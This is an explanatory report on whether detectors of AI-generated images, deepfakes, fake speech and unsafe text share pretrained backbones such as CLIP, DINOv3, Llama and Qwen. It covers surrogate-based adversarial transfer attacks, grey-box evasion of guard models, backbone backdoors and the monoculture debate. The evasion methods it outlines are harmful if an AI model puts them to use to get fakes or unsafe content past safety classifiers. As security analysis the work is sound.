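# Shared foundation model backbones as a single point of failure for detectors

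## Detectors, pretrained backbones and surrogate attacks

A detector is a model that sorts inputs into two classes, such as photographs and AI-generated images, genuine videos and deepfakes (AI-altered or AI-generated footage of people), or harmless and harmful text. Many builders now start with a large network, called the backbone, that a company or laboratory has already trained on general data and released to the public. They then add a small classifier of their own, called the head. The backbone turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, which the head uses to classify the input.

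Well-known backbones include OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO and Llama. These are foundation models, a term that the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced for models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Detectors built on the same foundation model may share its faults, and an attacker can download that model and look for those faults in private.

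### A detector made of CLIP and a linear head

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, built a detector of AI-generated images from CLIP and almost nothing else. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its own caption end up with similar features. Nothing in that training concerned fakes. The version that Ojha and colleagues chose turns any image x into 768 numbers, f(x). Their head multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with an offset b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

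p(x) = σ(w · f(x) + b)

Here w is the list of weights and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes its input to a value between 0 and 1. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the detector labels the image fake. Training adjusts only w and b, 769 numbers in all. CLIP's weights stay as OpenAI published them, so the backbone is called frozen. Fine-tuning also changes some or all of the backbone's weights.

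Ojha and colleagues trained the head on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, an early generative adversarial network (GAN). They then tested it on fakes from generators absent from the training data, including diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in steps. They compared it with an older detector, a ResNet-50 network with all its weights trained on the same task. On three newer generators, the ResNet-50 correctly classified 99% of the real images but only 3% to 5% of the fakes. It had learned to detect ProGAN's traces and classified images without them as real. The linear head on frozen CLIP averaged about 82% accuracy on the newer generators, against 53% to 58% for versions of the fully trained network.

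As a control, they also trained all of CLIP on the ProGAN images. This version averaged 60.6% across 19 test sets, while the linear head on the untouched backbone averaged 81.4%. The gain therefore came from leaving CLIP unchanged, which gives builders who want to catch unfamiliar fakes a reason to freeze the backbone besides saving money.

### Why builders work this way

Saving money is still a large part of the reason for building detectors on pretrained backbones. In *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) explain that a few rich companies pretrain the models, because individuals cannot afford to, and customers adapt them. Adapting a model is cheap. *SSAFE* (2026), which covers a detector built on a newer backbone, points out that training a linear head on a frozen backbone is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that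 is only locally best. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) list lighter hardware requirements and the ability to learn from few examples among the attractions of the design.

A detector built on CLIP features can need surprisingly few training images. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2023) fitted a linear classifier to these features, using training sets that ranged from ten pairs of real and generated images to 100,000. It measured performance by AUROC (also written AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On unprocessed images, the AUROC was consistently above 0.85 for GANs and diffusion models, though clearly lower for commercial tools. When the images had been compressed and resized in ways typical of social networks,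 ten pairs were no longer enough, but a hundred came close to the best result.

The same experiment shows why researchers prefer AUROC to plain accuracy. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks items, while accuracy also depends on the chosen threshold. As Cozzolino and colleagues added training images, the ranking improved, but accuracy on some generators fell because the best threshold had moved from the 0.5 they had fixed in advance.

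The main attraction of pretrained backbones is probably their better results on unseen generators, and newer backbones have improved these results further. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that linear heads trained on the output of a single diffusion model generalised well to all the other diffusion models tested, and also withstood common kinds of image degradation. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on images from one version of Stable Diffusion and tested them on four collections gathered from social media and internet forums. A head on DINOv3 averaged 94.0% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for the best specialised detector and only 61.7% for the CLIP detector of Ojha and colleagues, trained on the same images. The 2023 method of training a linear head on a pretrained backbone therefore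 still works well, but CLIP is no longer the best backbone for it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that newer backbones do better because their training data, scraped from the web, already contained many synthetic images. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not train backbones with and without such images.

CLIP-based detectors do not always generalise from one type of generator to another. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) trained CLIP-based heads on images from diffusion models and tested them on a benchmark made up mostly of GAN images. Mean average precision, a ranking score, fell to 0.42, when guessing would score about 0.5. Ojha and colleagues had also trained on diffusion images and tested on GAN images, but scored 0.97. They used 800,000 training images, while Willi and colleagues used fewer than 10,000, and the generators also differed,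 so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

### Attacks by way of a surrogate

None of those tests used images designed to fool the detector. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies making such inputs as evasion, in which the attacker changes only the model's input, not the model itself. An attacker targeting a detector usually wants it to pass a fake as real.

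Every experiment sets a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Without one, the attacker could simply replace the picture, so a success rate means little unless the budget is given with it. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, write the condition as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image and ε is the budget, so no single colour value may change by more than ε. They set ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Musso and colleagues used the same budget, and their altered images scored on average 0.989 on an index of structural similarity where 1 means identical.

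An attacker often cannot look inside the detector they want to fool (the target). They can, however, obtain or train another model (the surrogate), craft an adversarial example against it, and submit that example to the target. If the example fools the target too, it has transferred. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define transferability as the ability of an attack against one model to work against a different, possibly unknown one. Examples made on detector A may fool detector B more often than examples made on B fool A, so Mamede and colleagues test each pair in both directions.

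A public backbone is attractive to such an attacker. In the running example, someone who downloads CLIP and trains a linear head on it has a surrogate that differs from the target only in 769 numbers. Bommasani and colleagues similarly observed that a thief copying a detector of this kind needs to recover only its difference from the public model.

Researchers classify attacks as white-box, black-box or grey-box by how much the attacker knows. In NIST's scheme, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between. For detectors with a public backbone, the important grey-box case is an attacker who knows the backbone but not the head. Musso and colleagues use the term in this sense. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan,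 Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordinary image classifiers, treats knowledge of the backbone as the minimum for any grey-box attack. Papers use these labels somewhat differently. Mamede and colleagues call every attack on a detector other than the surrogate itself black-box, even though some of their surrogate-target pairs were built from the same pretrained network.

Attack success rates need even more care, because studies use different denominators. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 fakes before an attack, and the attack then gets 40 of the remaining 80 past it. Mamede and colleagues, who count only fakes that the target caught beforehand, would report 50%. Musso and colleagues likewise count only images that the detector first judged correctly. Arakelyan and colleagues divide by all test images and would report 60% if the original 20 still passed, so their figure includes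 the detector's ordinary errors. The rate also depends on whether a study averages over many surrogates or credits the attacker with the best one for each image. Some papers also give the AUROC before and after the attack, which can drop below 0.5 when the attack makes fakes look more real to the detector than real images do.

### The "single point of failure" claim

Bommasani and colleagues described the worry in words that later authors repeat. They started from homogenization, the growing reliance of applications on the same few methods and models, which means that both improvements and defects in a shared model reach every application built on it. The chapter on security, by Florian Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li, compares a foundation model to an operating system, which attracts attackers because so many programs depend on it. They wrote that a foundation model "may become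 a single point of failure" and that adversarial examples against it "could more easily transfer to adapted applications". They had reason to hedge both statements, because the one result they cite at this point is a snippet of text that could make language models such as GPT-2 produce a predefined output. That result shows a weakness in the foundation model itself and is not yet evidence about classifiers that other people build on it.

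The same chapter also argues that applications can inherit strengths as well as weaknesses, so a foundation model could serve as a security "choke point", where one good defence protects everything downstream. The owner of a shared layer can usually spend far more on its security than the maker of any one application. Tramèr and his co-authors did not settle whether this benefit outweighs the risk. A later chapter, on AI safety, adds a concern that applies directly to detectors. If several critical functions rely on one model, they could all fail at the same time, along with the failsafes meant to catch those failures.

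Jia and colleagues also made the operating-system comparison, but without the hedge. They wrote that a security or privacy problem in a pretrained model "leads to a single point of failure for the AI ecosystem". Their clearest support comes from backdoors, where an attacker tampers with the backbone so that every classifier built on it reacts to a hidden trigger. In the running example, by contrast, the attacker leaves CLIP as OpenAI released it and exploits weaknesses it already has. On evasion, they cite a remedy, which is to include adversarial examples in pretraining. Classifiers built on backbones trained this way were much more robust than classifiers built on ordinary ones. Classifiers can therefore inherit robustness from a backbone, and it is natural to infer, though this result does not show, that they inherit weaknesses too.

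### Three questions inside the claim

As applied to detectors, the claim bundles together three statements that could be true or false independently.

It is unclear how widely detectors share backbones. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that almost all leading language-processing models derived from a handful of foundation models, but they also warned that most public knowledge concerns research, while companies keep their deployed systems private. Sharing is also a matter of degree. CLIP is a family of models, and Ojha and colleagues tested two members with quite different architectures. Even detectors built on the same network may use features from different layers. Ojha and colleagues used the last layer, while Cozzolino and colleagues used the one before it.

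A weakness in the backbone may not survive the training of the detector. An attacker may shift CLIP's features a long way and still fail to fool the detector if its head gives little weight to the features that moved. Fine-tuning also changes the backbone, so the attacker's downloaded copy no longer exactly matches the network in the target. Only experiments can show how much protection either effect gives.

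A shared backbone is a single point of failure only if detectors on different backbones fail on different inputs. If they fail on the same inputs, swapping the backbone would gain nothing. The evidence on this also bears on the wider debate about monoculture, the reliance of many systems on one component. Willi and colleagues found that CLIP-based detectors and detectors of low-level image traces fail in different ways, and they cite earlier work in which adversarial examples rarely transferred between CLIP and convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50. But the two kinds of detector also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison cannot settle whether detectors built on, say, CLIP and DINO would fail differently. Results from Zhou and colleagues hint that different backbones can share weaknesses even without an attacker. Their backbones came from separate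 projects and included both caption-trained and image-only models, yet they report that the newer generation as a whole performs poorly on images with only a small edited region and on real photographs that have only been passed through the encoding and decoding stage of an image generator.

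## Which backbones detectors are built on

### Image detectors

Two 2026 contests at NTIRE, a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, provide an unusually clear record of what image detectors are built on, because the organisers published which backbones the leading teams used. Both contests ranked detectors by AUROC and tested them on images degraded by noise, blur, compression and similar damage.

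In the first contest, teams had to tell genuine faces from faces that software had swapped or reanimated. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 of the entries. Several teams used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training a small correction to some of its weights. Others used Effort, a published detector that adapts only part of CLIP.

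| Rank | Team | Backbone | How the team used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | DINOv3 Large | LoRA |
| 2 | INTSIG | DINOv3 Huge and Large, MetaCLIP 2 Huge | Five fine-tuned models |
| 3 | Ant International | DINOv3 | Two models, trained separately |
| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | DINOv2 Giant, CLIP Large | LoRA on DINOv2, CLIP frozen |
| 5 | ACVLab | CLIP Large | Effort-style fine-tuning |
| 6 | Reagvis Labs | CLIP Large, DINOv3 Large | LoRA on CLIP, about 0.03% of DINOv3 tuned |
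| 7 | HIT-VIRLAB | FSFM Base, pretrained on faces | Starting point for training |
| 8 | Anonymous | CLIP Large | LoRA |
| 9 | Zeke | CLIP Large | Public detector, unchanged |
| 10 | TCD Vision | CLIP Large | Effort |
| 11 | PSU | CLIP Large and Base, SigLIP, EVA-02, DINOv2, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet | Frozen or almost frozen |
| 12 | AI4Good | ConvNeXt, DeiT, ViT | Several models combined |
| 13 | Acube | ConvNeXt Small | Frozen at first, then fine-tuned |
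| 14 | NTR | DINOv3 Base | Frozen, with a linear head |

Eleven of the 14 entries, including the first six, use a model from the DINO or CLIP family. Seven start from the same model, the large version of OpenAI's CLIP, and five use some size of DINOv3. In at least 24 of the 91 possible pairs of entries, both detectors are built on the same downloaded model.

Combining several models, as many teams did, does not necessarily spread the risk. Ant International called its third-placed entry an ensemble of "architecturally-diverse" transformers, but both members come from DINOv3. They differ in how they summarise its output: one reads a single overall summary, and the other learns which patches of the image to attend to. INTSIG did add a model from another family, MetaCLIP 2, with the stated aim of "reducing correlated errors in the ensemble". Even so, the other four of its five equally weighted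 members are DINOv3 models. (Whether such mixtures resist an attacker is a separate matter, taken up later.)

A detector could use a popular backbone and still do badly. NTR's detector, a linear head on frozen DINOv3, came last with an AUROC of 0.60, while ShallowReal scored 0.92 on the same test with a larger DINOv3. NTR trained only on the organisers' 1,000 images, whose fakes all came from one face-swapping method. HIT-VIRLAB used a face-specific backbone of 92 million parameters and scored 0.84, the same as a Reagvis Labs entry about eight times as large. HIT-VIRLAB scored lower than Reagvis Labs on a second, private test, 0.76 to 0.79, but its results still suggest that builders have usable alternatives to DINO and CLIP.

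The second contest covered AI-generated images of every kind. It received 20 valid entries, and *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the top nine. The scores below are averages over two sets of degraded images.

| Rank | Team | Backbone | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | DINOv3 (six copies) | 0.972 |
| 2 | Ant International | DINOv3 7B (two copies) | 0.972 |
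| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | EVA-CLIP | 0.925 |
| 4 | INTSIG | DINOv3 Huge, MetaCLIP 2 Giant | 0.913 |
| 5 | vincentlc | SigLIP 2 Giant | 0.873 |
| 6 | UESTC | CLIP Large, SigLIP | 0.868 |
| 7 | Reagvis Labs | CLIP Large, SigLIP 2, EVA-02, a small forensic network | 0.860 |
| 8 | PSU | The same seven backbones as in the deepfake contest | 0.841 |
| 9 | ShallowReal | DINOv3 Large | 0.834 |

Five of the nine use DINO models. The other four use CLIP or a related model that also learned by matching images to captions. The two tables overlap because five teams entered both contests, so they should not be added together as if they were independent samples. ShallowReal used the same backbone and head design in both contests and came first in one and ninth in the other.

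Some of this concentration comes from testing rather than habit. Before the second contest, Ant International compared DINOv3 with three other large backbones and chose DINOv3 because its performance kept improving with model size. UESTC compared eight backbone families, including DINO, and chose CLIP and SigLIP. Teams looking for the best available backbone can therefore end up with the same few models without copying one another.

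The preferred backbone is also changing. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) still singles out CLIP as the pretrained model that recent detectors exploit. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards models trained on images alone, especially DINOv3. In the paper's own comparison, which used the same kind of head on every backbone, DINOv3 generalised best to unseen generators. If builders follow such results, their reliance will shift from CLIP to DINOv3.

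### Guard models for text

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 of them and lists the base model, or backbone, of each. Eight derive from Alibaba's Qwen, six from Meta's Llama, two from Google's Gemma, one from Mistral, and one from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The table groups these 18 by product and adds five products from other sources. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, also names the base models of IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 detects prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that reads it. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) name the base models of Aegis and of their own models.

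| Guard model | Developer | Base model | Versions among the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 to 4 | Meta | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | 5 |
| NemotronGuard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | 2 |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1 |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | Qwen2.5 | 2 |
| Octopus | Alibaba | Qwen2.5 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 2 |
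| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 1 |
| Aegis | NVIDIA | Llama Guard, itself built on Llama 2 | – |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Granite | – |
| AprielGuard | ServiceNow | A reduced version of ServiceNow's own base model | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | mDeBERTa | – |
| Opir | Knowledgator and Wordcab | DeBERTaV3, mDeBERTaV3, Ettin, mmBERT | – |

Llama and Qwen account for 14 of the 18 guards, but much of that is because two companies build on their own models. Meta made five of the six Llama-based guards, and Alibaba made six of the eight based on Qwen. Of the nine products that Wu and colleagues tested, only NemotronGuard, WildGuard and PolyGuard are built on another organisation's model. Smaller classifiers add some variety. Most guard models generate their verdict as text, while Prompt Guard 2 and Opir use compact encoders, which read a text and output scores. But Prompt Guard 2 and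 Opir's larger multilingual model are both built on mDeBERTa.

Whether the choice of base drives performance is less clear for text than for images. Wu and colleagues found that guards built on Qwen generally detected unsafe content better than guards of similar size on other bases. But three of the four Qwen guards were trained on more than a million examples each, and no guard on another base had a published figure above 515,000. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the base more directly in *EXPGUARD* by rebuilding their own guard on the Mistral model that WildGuard uses. They saw similar results and concluded that their guard's small lead over WildGuard on public tests of prompts did not come from the base. A developer might therefore lose little performance by avoiding the popular bases.

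### Speech detectors

Detectors of synthetic speech also tend to start from a few public models, although the evidence is researchers' descriptions of their field rather than a tally. The usual choices are wav2vec 2.0, its multilingual version XLS-R, HuBERT and WavLM. All four learned by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled recordings. *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion* (2025) reports that participants in ASVspoof 5, a contest in detecting fake speech, widely used the base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes WavLM, HuBERT and XLS-R as widely adopted.

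*Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) calls models of this kind the "de facto frontend" for the task. Like the CLIP detector in the previous section, the browser plugin it presents adds a linear layer on top of an unmodified backbone, in this case XLS-R. Other developers retrain the whole backbone, which *When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes as potentially effective but resource-intensive.

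Some detectors use other backbones. *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge* (2025) presents a detector built on Dasheng, a model for sounds in general, and reports that general-audio models outperformed speech models on unfamiliar data. In *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) used HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 but trained their feature extractors on data that included fake speech, so an attacker who downloaded the public HuBERT would have the same design but different weights.

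### Degrees of sharing

"The same backbone" can therefore mean several things, and they give an attacker very different amounts of help.

At one extreme, the whole detector is public. Zeke, which placed ninth in the deepfake contest, submitted a CLIP-based detector released by other researchers, without further training. An attacker could download the same detector, including its head, and would not need a surrogate.

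When a detector uses a frozen backbone, as NTR's detector and the browser plugin do, the attacker has an exact copy of everything except the head. This is also true of detectors that read other layers of the backbone. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) describes one of these, RINE, as using features from CLIP's intermediate layers.

Fine-tuned copies start from the same weights and then move apart. LoRA makes the difference explicit. It leaves a weight matrix W of the backbone as it was and adds a correction:

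W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here A and B are the matrices that training adjusts, r (the rank) is the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α sets the size of the correction. ShallowReal used r = 32 and α = 64. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 1,048,576. The attacker already has W and lacks only the correction, but a correction with few numbers can still change the features a good deal. Retraining every weight can also leave a model close to its original weights. In the second contest, Ant International retrained all of one DINOv3 model, but with a single pass over the data and in very small steps.

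Detectors share fine-tuning methods as well as backbone weights. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' detector uses DINOv3 Large with the same LoRA rank and scale as ShallowReal, and its head receives the same three kinds of summary from the backbone. An attacker could follow a published recipe like this to build a surrogate that is closer to the target detector than the bare backbone is.

Some detectors are built on a model that was itself fine-tuned from a shared backbone. NVIDIA's Aegis is a fine-tuned Llama Guard, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2. Reagvis Labs started its DINOv3 branch from weights that another group had already tuned on deepfakes. A table that lists only the original backbone omits the intermediate model, which is more closely related to the detector.

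Sharing only a model family is a much weaker link, because different versions and sizes have different weights. The 18 guard models of Wu and colleagues form 153 pairs. Both models come from the same family in 44 pairs, but from the same release and size in only three. One of these pairs is Llama Guard 3 8B with NemotronGuard, and the other two each match a Qwen3Guard with a YuFeng-XGuard, both from Alibaba. Counting only pairs with the same release and size, the guard models are far less concentrated than the deepfake detectors, where at least 24 of 91 pairs had a model in common.

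Further training can make detectors built on the same model perform differently. Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B are both built on Qwen3-8B. Their F1 scores, which combine missed harmful items and false alarms into one figure, were almost equal on prompts, at 88.4% and 88.3%. On the written reasoning of language models, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 75.7% and YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 84.3%. These overall scores don't measure whether the two detectors miss the same items.

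The loosest connection between backbones is through training data and methods. CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP share a training method, but each has its own weights. If Zhou and colleagues are right that recent backbones benefit from synthetic images in their web-scraped training data, models from unrelated projects may have learned similar cues from similar images.

Detectors built on different backbones can also share training data for the detection task. Wu and colleagues list the public dataset HH-RLHF among the training data for early versions of Llama Guard, which is built on Llama, and for ShieldGemma, which is built on Gemma. The Qwen-based PolyGuard builds on the training data of the Mistral-based WildGuard. If two such guards let the same prompt through, the cause may be their shared training data rather than their backbones. To attribute a shared failure to the backbone, an experiment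 has to keep the training data the same.

### What the counts leave out

The tables cover detectors whose makers chose to describe them, and contest entries are built under different constraints from products. Gushchin and colleagues report that Ant International's pair of DINOv3 models processed 2.21 images per second on one A100, a data-centre processor, and used 78 gigabytes of its memory. At that rate, a platform receiving 100 million images a day would need more than 500 A100s, so it would have good reason to choose a smaller detector.

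Several companies, including Ant International, INTSIG and TeleAI, disclosed the backbones of their contest entries. This is useful evidence of what their engineers consider effective, but it doesn't establish which backbones their products use. For text, developers such as Meta, Google and NVIDIA name the base models of their downloadable guard models. The backbones of online-only services are harder to identify. Choi and colleagues give the size of every downloadable guard model in their comparison, but not of the OpenAI and Microsoft moderation services.

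The counts also give every detector equal weight. A single classifier on a large platform may screen more images in a day than all the contest entries ever will, so its backbone matters more than the counts reflect.

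## The monoculture argument in computer security

Security specialists argued over a similar concentration two decades ago, when most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case against it in *CyberInsecurity*. They cited a market survey that put Windows at 94% of US consumer sales in 2002, and argued that this near-monopoly created a security risk beyond any flaws in Microsoft's code. The trade association that published their report had already criticised Microsoft during its antitrust case, but said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

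### Geer's argument and the replies

Copies of a program share its flaws, so an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that works on one Windows machine should work on the rest. Geer and colleagues pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms, or self-spreading programs, that had recently hit Windows machines. The worms spread fast because the software on the next computer was highly predictable. Each machine they took over went on to attack others, a process that the report calls cascade failure.

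Computers that share a flaw can fail together, which makes backups less useful. A company keeps a second disk because two disks rarely fail on the same day, but a worm that takes down one computer can also take down a second with the same flaw. Users cannot count on the vendor's fixes either. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited, but many users had not installed it when the worm struck six months later. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended diversification, similar to farmers growing more than one crop, and proposed that no operating system should make up more than half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

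In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a pair of short essays, Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity costs money. A company that runs several systems has to develop its in-house applications for each one. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one.

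Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, doubted that diversifying operating systems would work at all. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports his debate with Geer, in which he observed that Slammer had measurably slowed the internet by infecting a tiny fraction of 1% of its machines. If so few machines can do that, he said, two operating systems would not be enough and the world would need millions.

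Geer later described the choice between identical and varied computers as a trade-off. In *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007), he wrote that identical computers are easy to manage on an industrial scale, but no single pathogen can reach all of a varied population. He cited simulations from George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike.

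In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier, another of the seven, still considered monocultures dangerous but found three weaknesses in the case he had helped to make. First, computers that run the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, so they are less alike than potatoes of one variety. The Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two maintained by less expert staff. Third, two systems add little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and they may even make a network less secure, because an attacker can get in through whichever is weaker.

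### The arithmetic of joint failure

How much a second variety helps depends on how often the two fail on the same input. Suppose two detectors miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of the fakes in some collection. The fraction that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the failure correlation, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, "detector 1 misses" and "detector 2 misses". It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same items, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

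If two detectors each miss 10% of fakes and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, of fakes get past both. If r = 0.6, the correlation adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054, and 6.4% get past both. The second detector then misses 64% of the fakes that get past the first, while an owner who assumed independence would expect it to miss 10%.

The same correlation does more damage to the calculation when the detectors are good:

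| Each detector misses | Both miss if r = 0 | Both miss if r = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6.4% | 6.4 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.604% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.06% | 600 |

A low r does not always mean that adding a second detector helps. Suppose one detector misses 10% of fakes and a better one misses 1%, and the weaker detector misses every fake that the better one misses. Adding the weaker detector to the better one catches no additional fakes, yet r is only about 0.30, because r can reach 1 only when both detectors have the same miss rate. Interpreting r therefore requires knowing both miss rates.

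Correlation can also work in the defenders' favour, which supports Schneier's worry about the weaker system. Suppose two websites each run one of the detectors that miss 10% of fakes, and an attacker needs only one site to accept a fake. The chance that at least one detector misses it is p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss), which is 19% if r = 0 and 13.6% if r = 0.6. Using different detectors helps when a fake has to pass both, or when the main fear is that it will spread everywhere at once, but it hurts when a fake needs to pass only one.

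### Programs that fail together

Software engineers had tested the assumption of independent failure well before Geer's report. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method's cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems until cheap code from language models led people to experiment with it again.

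For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

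The versions were individually very reliable: six never failed, and the worst handled 99% of the cases correctly. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them. By chance alone, they would have shared less than one failure. Their failure correlation is about 0.59, so the value of 0.6 in the example above is quite possible for systems whose makers never met.

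About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, but programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Another fault, an overlooked case in checking whether three points lie on a straight line, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 cases where the second did. Knowing that two systems share a flaw is therefore not enough to predict how often they will fail together, which has to be measured by running both on the same inputs.

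Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper criticized the method only mildly, concluding that combining versions may bring less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, and that the finding might not extend to other programs. Using the same data, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three versions, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these groups were still considerably less reliable than some single versions.

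### Shared difficulty

Programs can fail together even if their authors make no mistake in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) traced such failures to the fact that some inputs are harder than others. In their model, as Littlewood and colleagues explain it, θ(x) is the chance that a program fails on input x, if one picks the program at random from all those that developers might have written. Two separately developed programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

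P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the joint failure rate expected if failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs, in which a single program fails with probability 0.0058. Independence would make the joint failure rate 0.0000336, but the actual rate is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

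Detectors with different backbones can still tend to miss the same fakes, because some fakes are harder for every detector. In a hypothetical set of fakes, 90% are easy and any detector misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and any detector misses 82%. Each detector then misses 10% overall. Two detectors that share nothing and fail independently on any given fake would still both miss about 6.8% of the set, a failure correlation of 0.64. Someone who measured that correlation between two CLIP-based detectors might wrongly attribute it to CLIP. To find out what the backbone contributes, a study has to test pairs with different backbones on the same fakes and see whether their correlation is lower.

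A later model covers the case where developers make their systems different on purpose. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), gave each development method its own difficulty function. For methods A and B, the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy under the other, and the pair then does better than independent systems would. Choosing a different backbone is a deliberate difference in method, and it helps to the extent that fakes hard to spot from CLIP's features are easier to spot from, say, DINO's.

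### Combined antivirus engines

Antivirus engines are a closer precedent for detectors than missile software is, because they also classify inputs from people trying to get past them. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) took 1,599 malicious files that decoy computers had collected in 2008 and submitted each one daily, for up to 30 days, to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many engines. They discarded six of the 32 engines for missing more than 10% of the files, so that weak products would not inflate the benefit of combining engines.

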